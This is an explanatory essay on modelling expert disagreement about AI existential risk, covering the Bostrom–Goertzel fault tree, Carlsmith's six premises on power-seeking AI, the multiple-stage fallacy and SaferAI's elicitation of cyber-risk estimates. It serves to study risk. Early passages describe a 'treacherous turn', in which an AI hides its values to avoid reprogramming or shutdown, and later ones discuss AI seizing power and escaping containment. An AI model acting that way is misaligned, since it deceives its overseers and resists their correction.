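*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses a fault tree to model a published dispute between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. Bostrom argued in a 2014 book that superintelligence could be catastrophic, and Goertzel responded in articles in 2015 and 2016. The paper identifies three disagreements between them.

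One disagreement is about whether people could detect bad values in an AI that is still less intelligent than they are. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise reprogram it or shut it down, and acts on its real values once it is too strong to stop. Goertzel thinks such an AI would be a poor liar and would probably misbehave before it had learned what people object to and how to fake good behaviour. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble".

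The two men also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI values people would want it to have. Bostrom points out that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is easier to build in than anything resembling human values. Goertzel, drawing on the researcher Kaj Sotala, replies that AI systems are getting better at learning complicated things, and that human values may be harder to learn than most concepts but not extraordinarily hard.

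Finally, Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether an AI that started with bad values would keep them. Bostrom expects it to protect its goals from change, because a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice. He concedes that these values might be abstract enough to permit much that people would find abhorrent.

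Baum and colleagues' model, ASI-PATH, has six conditions joined by AND gates. Superintelligence must be possible, and somebody must create an AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. Containment must fail, so that the AI gains enough power to dominate the world. People must fail to give it safe goals, it must fail to give itself safe goals, and no other agent must deter it. The risk is the product of the six probabilities. Baum and colleagues set the first two and the last to 1, because the dispute doesn't concern them. They gave the others these values:

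| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 |

Baum and colleagues produced all of these numbers themselves. They inferred the first two columns from Bostrom's and Goertzel's writings, and set the weights according to whose argument they thought was stronger.

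Bostrom's column gives a risk of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.51, and Goertzel's gives 0.10. With Baum and colleagues' weights, the result is 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 = 0.25. Equal weights give 0.26, which is close only by coincidence, because Baum and colleagues give more weight to Goertzel on the first two conditions and to Bostrom on the third, and the effects nearly cancel.

The fivefold gap between Bostrom and Goertzel is the product of three ratios: 1.2 for containment, 2.25 for the goals people give the AI and 1.9 for the goals it gives itself. The treacherous turn seems to matter least because the modellers chose to allow a difference of only ten percentage points on containment. They did so because detecting an AI's values is just one part of containing it.

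Baum and colleagues also remark that the two men seem to agree that the risk is major, since even Goertzel's total of 0.10 is very high. This agreement depends on the three conditions whose probabilities Baum and colleagues set to 1. One of these is that someone creates a self-improving AI of this kind, and they think the chance of that is far below 1. If that chance were 0.01, Goertzel's total would be 0.001, about the same as the median skeptic's estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. Baum and colleagues stress that they made the estimates quickly, as an illustration, and that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

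### How strongly to confine an AI

Baum and colleagues applied the model to confinement, cutting an AI off from the outside world, for instance by disconnecting it from the internet. Confinement should make containment less likely to fail, but it could also make it harder to give the AI safe goals, because an AI with less contact with people has less opportunity to learn their values. Bostrom has proposed a single international project whose scientists would work in physical isolation. Goertzel prefers an open project, in which the AI deals with many people as it develops.

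Because the model multiplies its probabilities, confinement reduces the risk only if it lowers the chance that containment fails by a larger factor than it raises the chance of unsafe goals. Baum and colleagues didn't estimate either effect. In an invented example, strong confinement halves the chance that containment fails but raises the chance that people fail to give the AI safe goals to 0.95.

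| | Risk without confinement | Risk with confinement |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's values | 0.51 | 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.27 |
| Goertzel's values | 0.10 | 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.12 |

Isolating the AI nearly halves the risk on Bostrom's values and raises it by about a fifth on Goertzel's. Isolation does little harm on Bostrom's values because people will probably fail to give the AI safe goals anyway, but on Goertzel's they have a good chance of succeeding, which isolation would waste. Each man's policy makes sense given the values Baum and colleagues assigned to him. The researchers suggest that developers might avoid the trade-off by putting a large record of human decisions and ethical reflection inside the confined environment.

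### Whether the two men would accept the translation

There is little direct evidence about this. Baum and colleagues thank Goertzel for comments on a draft, which doesn't mean that he endorsed the numbers, and mention none from Bostrom. In the model, they describe Bostrom's view on giving an AI good values in his opponent's words, calling it "the difficulty thesis", a phrase they take from Goertzel, who was citing Sotala.

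Goertzel would have good reason to object to the structure. In ASI-PATH, an AI to which people have given safe goals never causes a catastrophe. But if all superintelligent minds converge on the same values, an AI that starts with good values could drift away from them. Baum and colleagues describe this possibility in their text, but the tree has no branch for it. With full convergence, an AI's starting values would not affect its final ones. If the chance that the final values are unsafe is 0.5, as in the table, adding the branch would raise Goertzel's total risk from 0.10 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Bostrom's total would barely change, since he expects an AI to keep the goals it has. The gap between their totals would shrink from fivefold to about twofold, even though neither man's views had changed.

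Baum and colleagues also define containment inconsistently. They introduce the third probability as the chance that the AI *is* contained, but everywhere else they treat it as the chance that containment fails. Following the written definition would give 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.34 for Bostrom instead of 0.51. Goertzel's figure would stay the same, because his value for this probability is 0.5 either way.

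### A map of the whole debate

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to cover far more of the debate. It grew out of the diagram of cruxes that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew in 2019. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the team, which began publishing its map in 2021 and asked readers to point out missing views.

According to the 2022 summary of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, the map begins with analogies and general beliefs about AI, such as what human evolution suggests about machines. Further modules cover the routes to high-level machine intelligence, how suddenly its abilities might grow, and whether training could produce systems that pursue goals of their own. The remaining modules cover the effect of safety research and how people might lose control.

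An arrow in the map means that information about one node should change the estimate for another. It doesn't always mean that the first causes the second. This definition made it easier to include arguments by analogy, because evidence about evolution can inform a forecast about AI without influencing AI. But a reader can't assume that changing the first node would change the second.

The team mapped much more than it quantified. In 2021, the numerical part was still largely a plan to collect expert estimates, and the 2022 software was only an initial version. A later article from the project, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, presents a working numerical model with about 150 objects, but most of it covers a single argument, the six premises of Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI.

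The article explains that arguments about AI risk are hard to merge because they come from different schools of thought, as many as five by some counts. These schools partly overlap, but each is worried about different threats, and their arguments often rest on incompatible concepts. Counting the arguments on each side doesn't help either, since many share assumptions.

### Extracting the diagram automatically

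Drawing such maps by hand takes experts a long time, so some researchers have tried to automate the work. Koçak and colleagues did so in the podcast study described in the previous section. Their system combined language models with software that checked whether every chain of premises was well formed and reached its conclusion, and sent faulty ones back for repair. The system produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, but the chains contain no probabilities, so they can't yield an estimate of risk.

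In his master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) set out to go further and produce Bayesian networks. His system extracts the structure of an argument from a text and adds the probabilities in a separate stage. His two main case studies are a textbook example about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, and Carlsmith's report. Both are easy cases, because language models have probably seen the textbook example many times in training, and Carlsmith numbered his premises and gave each a probability. A harder test would be to diagram an essay whose writer never states the structure, then ask the writer whether the diagram is right.

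Koçak and colleagues' method has had the more demanding test, the two students' review of its chains. But such a review shows only whether a diagram matches a text. A diagram that matches perfectly could still leave out a route to catastrophe that the speaker never thought of.

### What happened with the oil platforms

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* cites Rigs-to-Reefs, a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off southern California, as evidence that a shared model can bring opponents together. It reports that a model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on one plan after decades of deadlock, and that the state legislature then passed the plan almost unanimously.

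The modellers' own account is Henrion, Bernstein and Swamy (2015), in *A Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms*. The leases for the 27 platforms required the operators to remove them completely. The alternative was to cut them off 85 feet below the surface and leave the rest as artificial reefs. The team drew influence diagrams, which experts gradually filled in with data and formulas, and scored each option on eight objectives, including cost, air quality and fish production. The total score was

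U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₈u₈,

where each u is an option's score on one objective and each w is the importance that a user gives to it.

In a test on the largest platform, the only weight that could reverse the recommendation was the one on strict compliance with the leases. With that weight at zero, the model's recommendation was partial removal for all 27 platforms. With it equal to the weight on cost, the recommendation was complete removal for all of them. Uncertainty about the cost of removal made little difference. The model therefore helped to show that the crux was a question of values.

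Henrion and colleagues report a "near-consensus" for partial removal, with local environmental organisations as the only active dissenters, but they don't give the count of 20 out of 22. The California State Assembly's *AB 2503 floor analysis* (2010) lists seven organisations in support of the bill and two against, the Environmental Defense Center and Sierra Club California. These lists include only those who took a public position, so they neither confirm nor refute the count. The claim about the vote is better supported, since LegiScan's *CA AB2503* (2010) records a final Assembly vote of 68 to 2.

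It is less clear that the model caused the agreement. In an independent review for the Southern California Environmental Report Card, Hecht (2010) writes that legislators proposed the bill before the study came out, so the study could not meaningfully inform the lawmaking. Ocean Science Trust, which commissioned the study, says that legislators changed the bill to reflect some of the study's main findings. Both could be largely right if the study changed details of a bill that was already before the legislature. Hecht adds that both houses had passed a similar bill in 2001, years before the model existed, and that the governor vetoed it. He describes strong opposition from commercial fishermen and some environmental advocates.

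Money may also have helped. Partial removal was expected to save about $500 million, and Henrion and colleagues report near-consensus once the plan gave at least 55% of the savings to a public fund for ocean conservation.

The platform dispute was easier to model than the one about AI. The team could use the costs of 40 earlier decommissioning projects and years of fish counts, and according to Hecht, companies had already decommissioned about 3,000 platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. There is no such record for superintelligence. The parties to the platform dispute also wanted different things, so a weighted list of objectives suited them, whereas both sides in the debate on existential risk want humanity to survive and mostly disagree about what will happen. If the platform model did help, it did so by showing people who had reasonably good data that they differed over values. An AI model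 would have to narrow disagreements about causes and forecasts, for which there is far less data.

### What a shared diagram can hide

A box in the platform model could also mean different things to different people. Henrion and colleagues used "strict compliance" to represent several concerns they found hard to quantify, including long-term pollution and damage to natural ecosystems. Someone who cares about keeping contracts and someone who fears pollution would both give it a high weight, but new evidence about pollution should change only the second person's weight. The local groups also argued that excusing operators from compliance would encourage them to drill elsewhere. No objective in the model measured future drilling, so the groups could express this worry only by raising the weight on compliance.

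Legal liability was also not among the eight objectives. The study's report had concluded that liability for the reefs would be small and manageable. Yet the environmental group Coastkeeper says California never implemented the law, because it set unrealistic deadlines and didn't settle liability in a way the oil companies would accept. The parties could agree on everything in the diagram and still fail to carry out the plan because of an issue the diagram left out.

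When two frameworks are incompatible, a modeller can keep them separate and average their results. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* does this with Carlsmith's argument and broader "outside view" arguments, such as the argument that a more capable species tends to displace a less capable one. Users choose the weight of each. If one approach gives 0.10 and the other 0.40, and the first gets three times the weight, the combined figure is 0.175. This keeps the conflict visible, but nobody can trace the difference between 0.10 and 0.40 to a particular node, which is what the diagram was meant to make possible.

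Experts may also object to the diagram itself. Several specialists reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities for his premises, but a few entries are blank because, according to the article, the reviewers were reluctant to accept his way of dividing up the problem. A median or range of the remaining estimates leaves out these reviewers, who have the most basic disagreement with the model, so the group will look more united than it was.

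## Splitting a catastrophe into stages

A fault tree with only AND gates, like ASI-PATH, is a chain of stages. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses such a chain to estimate the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. It plans in pursuit of objectives, and its plans realistically account for what it would gain from having power over people.

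| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
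| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith's 65% for trillion-dollar damage applies only if the first three premises hold. Multiplying the first four probabilities gives his overall estimate for such damage, 14%. He gives premise 5 a probability of 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of the loss of all human control.

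Carlsmith rounds the total to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new values for the six premises, so readers can't tell which of them he had become more worried about.

### Sharing out a gap

The main benefit of the stages appears when a second person fills them in. If one person's probabilities are p₁ to p₆ and multiply to P, and the other's are q₁ to q₆ and multiply to Q, then

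log(P/Q) = log(p₁/q₁) + log(p₂/q₂) + … + log(p₆/q₆).

Dividing each term on the right by the total gives each premise's share of the gap, and the shares add up to exactly 100%.

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review a draft and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published links to twelve of the responses in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. One reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for three of the six premises. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters the same questions. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians of their final forecasts, from May 2023.

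| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Share of gap | Superforecasters | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 25% | 42% | 80% | −6% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 80% | 0% | 90% | −4% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 40% | 0% | 58% | −12% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 65% | 0% | 25% | 30% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 20% | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 28% | 40% | 27% |
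| Product | 5.1% | 0.52% | 100% | 0.21% | 100% |

Carlsmith's total is 9.9 times Aschenbrenner's because his estimates are 2.6 times as high for premise 1 (when powerful AI will arrive), twice as high for premise 5 (how easily people could correct it afterwards) and 1.9 times as high for premise 6 (how bad losing control would be). They could usefully discuss the first two, but they have no reason to argue about how hard alignment is. On premise 6, Aschenbrenner thought that the values of uncorrected systems would probably be only subtly wrong, and might even be better than human ones. This disagreement accounts for more than a quarter of the gap, and better forecasting wouldn't remove it.

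The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which is why those shares are negative. Their lower total comes entirely from the later premises, which assume that people have strong reasons to build APS systems and that alignment has proved hard. Premise 5 alone accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. Carlsmith regards the difference between 95% and 40% on premise 6 as largely a matter of ethics, which he gives as one reason for not deferring to them. He also found their written arguments unpersuasive and was unsure how far to trust their record as a guide to questions that take decades to resolve.

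The superforecasters' estimates for the separate stages don't match their direct estimate of the total. Asked for the probability that all six premises are true, they gave a median answer of 1%, about five times the 0.21% obtained by multiplying their medians for each premise. (Medians of separate answers needn't multiply to the median total.) Carlsmith's estimate is only five times their direct answer, but the stages account for a 25-fold gap. On a logarithmic scale, the mismatch between the superforecasters' two figures is nearly as large as the disagreement the table was supposed to explain. The shares are exact for two individuals who stand by their products, as Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner did, but only suggestive for groups.

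### A different split of the same argument

Merging two stages does no harm to this calculation, because their shares simply add up. Changing the order of the stages is another matter. Let *arrival* mean that premises 1 and 2 both hold by 2070. Carlsmith gives this a 52% chance and Aschenbrenner gives it 20%, and both give alignment a 40% chance of being hard if it happens. Suppose, as an invented addition, that both would give alignment only a 20% chance of being hard otherwise, because researchers would have more time. The modeller could then ask about alignment first:

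| | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 52% | 20% | 2.6 |
| Alignment is hard, given arrival | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Alignment is hard | 30.4% | 24% | 1.27 |
| Arrival, given that alignment is hard | 68.4% | 33.3% | 2.05 |

The top two rows multiply to 20.8% for Carlsmith and 8% for Aschenbrenner, and so do the bottom two. But the men agree completely about alignment in the top rows, while alignment accounts for about 10% of their overall gap in the bottom rows, even though neither has changed his views. Carlsmith expects AI sooner, which makes him more pessimistic about alignment when the question doesn't specify a date. The assumption that a later date would help is realistic. The researcher Nate Soares, who also reviewed the report, said he would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI came after 2070.

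A split also depends on which milestones the modeller picks. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence will exist by then. Carlsmith notes that both answers can be right because the definitions differ, but he questions whether the difference justifies so large a gap. The superforecasters' answer about APS systems suggests that they expect powerful AI sooner than he does, but a modeller who had asked only about general intelligence could easily have concluded the opposite.

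*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses another set of claims and maps them onto Carlsmith's premises. One separate claim is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. Carlsmith's closest equivalent, strategic awareness, is part of his definition of an APS system. Someone who doubts that AI will ever understand its situation would therefore give Carlsmith's premise 1 a lower probability, and would seem to disagree with him about the pace of progress.

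Some doubts have no stage of their own in either version. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the whole case needs a strong form of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. A reader convinced by this might lower their probability for premise 3, because systems that don't seek power would be easier to build, or for premise 4, or both. The shares would show which premises the reader had lowered, but it would take a conversation to find out that a single objection had changed several numbers.

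### How far apart the reviewers were

The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Soares. The highest is almost four million times the lowest. Half of the reviewers gave 2% or less, and four gave more than 10%. They also differed widely on individual premises. For premise 3, Thorstad gave 0.1% and an anonymous software engineer gave 80%. For premise 5, Thorstad gave 0.5% and Daniel Kokotajlo gave 95%.

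Several reviewers didn't estimate every stage as Carlsmith defined it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares answered a shorter version with three premises and replaced the APS definition with his own broader idea of which AI systems are dangerous. An anonymous computer scientist has no entry for premise 3, and the philosopher David Wallace has none for premise 6. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in the same format.

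The calculation still works when both people use the same premises. Carlsmith's probabilities for the shorter version are 65% that APS systems become possible, 35% that alignment is hard, and 20% that misaligned systems then cause an existential catastrophe. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which makes his overall probability about 17 times Carlsmith's. The three premises account for 9%, 35% and 55% of that gap, allowing for rounding. Most of Soares's hope comes from the possibility that powerful AI will take longer than expected, which falls under the first premise, where he and Carlsmith disagree least.

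### The multiple-stage objection

Soares thought his own 77% was probably too low, partly because he had multiplied stages to get it. He had in mind an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, whose main example is Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning it. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and six halves multiply to 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky finds three separate mistakes in arguments of this kind.

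One mistake is failing to update on the earlier stages. A candidate who reaches stage five has already won four times, so the forecaster should consider him much stronger than before. *Multiple stage fallacy* says that a low estimate in August may have been reasonable, and that the error was claiming that a Trump who had come that far would still have at most an even chance at each remaining stage.

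A hypothetical forecaster thinks there is a 3% chance that a candidate has hidden strength, which would give him a 0.9 probability of passing each of six stages. Without it, his probability of passing each stage would be 0.3. His chance of passing the first stage is therefore 0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.3, or about 32%. Each success makes hidden strength more likely, so his chance of passing each later stage, given that he passed all the earlier ones, rises to 35%, 43%, 57%, 73% and 83%. Multiplying the six numbers gives 1.7%, which is her probability that he wins. If she had used 32% for every stage, she would have got 0.1%.

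The product rule is therefore valid, and anyone who conditions properly can use it. Yudkowsky also makes a psychological claim, that people who only imagine a surprise change their minds less than people who live through one. In Carlsmith's chain, premise 5 applies to a world where companies have already deployed dangerous systems and the warnings didn't lead to an adequate response. Carlsmith did take this into account, writing that by then "things are looking dire", but nobody can tell from the number alone whether 40% is high enough.

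Another mistake is to treat an optional step as required. This is Umar's complaint from the two-factor model, and Carlsmith accepts it. He calls his total a lower bound because researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy them by accident. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he wrote that such scenarios didn't seem to make up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would rise to about 10%, a much larger increase than the percentage point or two he added in the report.

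The remaining mistake comes from reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Suppose a chain has six stages, each with a true probability of 95%, giving the outcome a 74% chance. Someone who thinks 95% sounds overconfident and enters 80% gets 26%. If a sceptic then persuades her to list twelve stages at 80%, she gets 7%. Yudkowsky points out that forecasts for Trump's last two stages would have had to be around 90% and 80% to match the markets, which most people would have found rash.

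This bias can also raise the product. If the true probability of a stage is 1%, someone reluctant to give extreme probabilities will enter a higher number. The bias doesn't affect everyone, either. Thorstad was willing to give extreme answers, and one superforecaster gave two premises 100% and a third 0.001%.

Carlsmith wrote the three-premise version partly to test whether the number of stages was lowering his estimate. If it was, fewer stages should give a higher estimate, but 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 is 4.6%. He doesn't claim much for this result, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent. They aren't quite consistent. The shorter version drops the requirement for strong incentives, which can't make the outcome less likely, so its total should be at least the 5.1% from the six-premise version. The difference is only rounding, but it shows that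 the second digit is not very reliable.

Soares's answers are better evidence that the number of stages isn't the main issue, because he used the same three premises as Carlsmith and his total was still 17 times as high.

A more direct test is to ask people for the total without multiplying, and compare. Good Judgment added a survey question for this. In the superforecasters' individual answers from September 2022, most totals are just the product of the stages, so they don't provide a check. Two answers stand out. One person's stages multiply to 0.007% against a stated total of 5%, and another's to 0.4% against 15%. Kokotajlo's stages multiply to 44%, and he gave a total of 65%. These people may have thought of other routes to catastrophe, or they may not have believed the numbers they entered for the stages. In either case, a modeller can use the comparison to decide whom to question.

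Yudkowsky recommends avoiding the method, which goes further than his three points justify. A commenter on his post recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project used it all the time, apparently without harm. Others disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets a critic dismiss any staged argument without finding a mistake in it. Some outcomes require many steps, and Carlsmith replies that a direct guess can hide how many. He adds that a bias in one method doesn't make the alternative better.

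### When survival is the chain

Soares's deeper complaint is that Carlsmith split catastrophe into a chain of required steps, when survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. The concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project share this view. Lifland raises a similar concern in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks that describing the task as avoiding catastrophe, rather than as reaching a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, may bias readers towards low estimates.

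Carlsmith's appendix includes versions worded in terms of survival, but they only negate each premise. Humanity still escapes catastrophe if any one of the six original premises is false, and the chance of escape is still about 95%. Soares thinks that listing ways to escape is itself misleading.

Vera, another invented estimator, accepts all six of Carlsmith's numbers and arrives at 5%. A friend then asks her what would have to go right if APS systems became possible by 2070. She says that researchers must learn to align them (80%), every capable developer must use the method (70%), and the arrangement must last (80%). These multiply to 45%, which leaves a 55% chance of failure. She multiplies that by the 65% chance that the systems become possible, and her estimate of the risk is now 36%.

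Vera can't hold both views. She may have assigned too little probability to the stages of the catastrophe, for any of the reasons Yudkowsky gives. But she may also have made the mistakes he describes in the other direction, by treating a safety measure as essential when humanity could survive without it. For example, one careless developer needn't cause a catastrophe if other AI systems can contain the damage, as LeCun expects.

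Listing separate routes to catastrophe can make an estimate too high, just as listing hurdles can make it too low. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this as the reverse of the multiple-stage problem. Suppose there are eight independent routes, each with a true probability of 1%. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. Someone who is unwilling to go below 5% and assigns that to each route gets 34%, and adding more routes raises the figure. If the routes overlap, so that the same failure of government would open several of them, treating them as independent exaggerates the total further.

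The choice of form also changes which disagreement looks largest. On the logarithmic scale, Carlsmith and Soares differ most over whether misaligned systems would go on to cause a catastrophe. Counting the ways to survive gives a different answer:

| How humanity escapes by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems don't become possible | 35 points | 15 points | 20 points |
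| They do, but alignment isn't much harder | 42 points | 4 points | 38 points |
| It is, but no catastrophe follows | 18 points | 4 points | 14 points |

By this measure, more than half of the 72-point gap comes from disagreement about whether alignment is hard. The probabilities are the ones both men gave for the shorter version, and only the method of dividing up the gap has changed.

Modellers can't choose between the two forms by arithmetic alone, because each assumes something different about what happens if nobody does anything special. Carlsmith has a sense that his scenario is "a very specific way things could go", and that visions of the future like it are usually wrong. Someone who feels this way will naturally ask how many things must happen before disaster. Rob Bensinger, commenting on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, pointed out that a 5% risk means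 95% confidence that no such disaster occurs. He regarded catastrophe as the naive extrapolation, so for him survival needs the chain of explanations. A modeller who draws only one of the two chains has already taken a side, so it is safer to have each person fill in both and explain any difference between the totals.

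## Getting numbers from experts

Carlsmith assigned probabilities to his six premises himself, and Baum and colleagues guessed the numbers Bostrom and Goertzel would have given. A modeller who wants numbers from other people needs expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from people who know the subject. Even a good procedure can't make up for missing evidence, but it can keep experts from unknowingly answering different questions or drifting towards the most senior person's view.

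### One estimate from start to finish

Suppose a modeller wants to know how often criminals break into a small firm's computer network. She starts by choosing experts who have seen break-ins from different sides, such as people who defend networks and people firms pay to attack them as a test.

She then defines the quantity. "The chance of a break-in" could refer to a single attempt or a whole year. If a gang makes 50 attempts a year and each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, so experts who answer 2% and 64% may agree completely.

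Next, she gives everyone the same baseline, drawn from records of past attacks. Each expert works alone at first and writes down an estimate with a range. Four of them say 2%, 3%, 4% and 30%. When they compare reasons, they find that the fourth expert assumed the gang had already bought a working password. The modeller rules this out, and in a second private round that expert lowers the estimate to 6% while the others keep theirs. The remaining spread, from 2% to 6%, is a real disagreement about attacks, so she should record it rather than press for a single answer.

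Researchers were already using the Delphi method to collect experts' judgements in 1963. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see a summary of the group's answers and reasons. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified version in which the experts discuss their first estimates, then revise them individually. The organisers combine the revised estimates with a formula, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

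In the IDEA protocol, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The last answer matters because people mean different things by "plausible". An expert who gives a range of 1% to 6% with 90% confidence claims to know much more than one who gives the same range with 50% confidence.

### SaferAI's method

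In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI built the IDEA protocol into a six-step method for estimating harm from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* defines risk as the product of three things: how often something sets off a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the harm that results. For deliberate attacks, SaferAI splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

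| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
| Annual harm | $20 million | $72 million | 3.6 |

The annual harm more than triples, although no factor rises by more than 60%. On the logarithmic scale used earlier to divide the gap between Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner, the higher chance of success accounts for only 37% of the increase. A test of whether AI makes each attack more effective would miss the rest.

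The first step is to choose scenarios. SaferAI's example lists of attackers, targets and types of attack allow 560 combinations, and its companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, models nine. The second step is to split each scenario into parameters. The cyber study takes the stages of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining access to a network and moving around inside it. Narrow stages are easier to estimate than a whole attack, and easier to match to a test of AI. But if the stages are too narrow, the model misses routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate. Experts may also imagine different attacks at different stages, and then the product of their estimates doesn't describe any single attack.

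In the third step, the team estimates the baseline, which is the risk when attackers get no significant help from AI, and asks a specialist to review it. SaferAI tested one reviewer by altering three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, so he was evidently checking the numbers. But an expert who can spot a planted error may still share his profession's mistakes about the real figures.

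The fourth step is to choose measurements of what an AI system can do, and the fifth is to ask experts how each parameter would change with those measurements. The sixth is to combine all the estimates by computer simulation, which the next section explains.

### From a test score to a parameter

SaferAI mostly measures AI systems with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that anyone can run on a new system. The cyber study uses Cybench, which has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them. For each parameter, the team picks about five tasks of increasing difficulty. It then asks experts what the parameter would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given one but usually failed at anything harder.

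An expert might put the chance of breaking into a firm at 5% without AI, and at 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 25% with AI at the five levels. If a new system's limit lies halfway between the third and fourth tasks, the model assigns it a 15% chance. The developer only has to run the benchmark and doesn't need to consult the experts again.

This convenience depends on whether experts can infer from a system's ability to solve a particular puzzle what else it could do. Sometimes the puzzle is far removed from the skill they are estimating. SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, in which attackers trick people into letting them in, so even the social engineering parameters depend on one of the two hacking benchmarks. The mapping also ends at the benchmark's hardest task, so it can't show how much further the risk has risen when a system solves everything.

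### Why SaferAI began with cyber attacks

AI was already raising the risk of cyber attacks, and people can measure much of the harm in dollars. They can also build a baseline from incident reports and crime statistics. But the data are poor, because attackers publicise their successes and not their failures, and firms often hide attacks to protect their reputations. It is particularly hard to establish how many groups of attackers there are and how often they attack.

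SaferAI concedes that it can't yet validate the results properly, because little data links real harm to the use of AI. It can compare one method with another, but two methods that agree may both be wrong. Attack statistics are also hard to interpret. AI systems improve while the statistics are being collected, so a rise in attacks can't easily be attributed to a particular level of ability. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI. One of its models already predicts a substantial rise in the number of ransomware attacks per group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and companies tracking cybercrime could check this.

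The organisation believes the method will also work for biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but has tested the method in depth only on cyber attacks. It makes no such claim about bias or effects on jobs.

### What nine cybersecurity experts did

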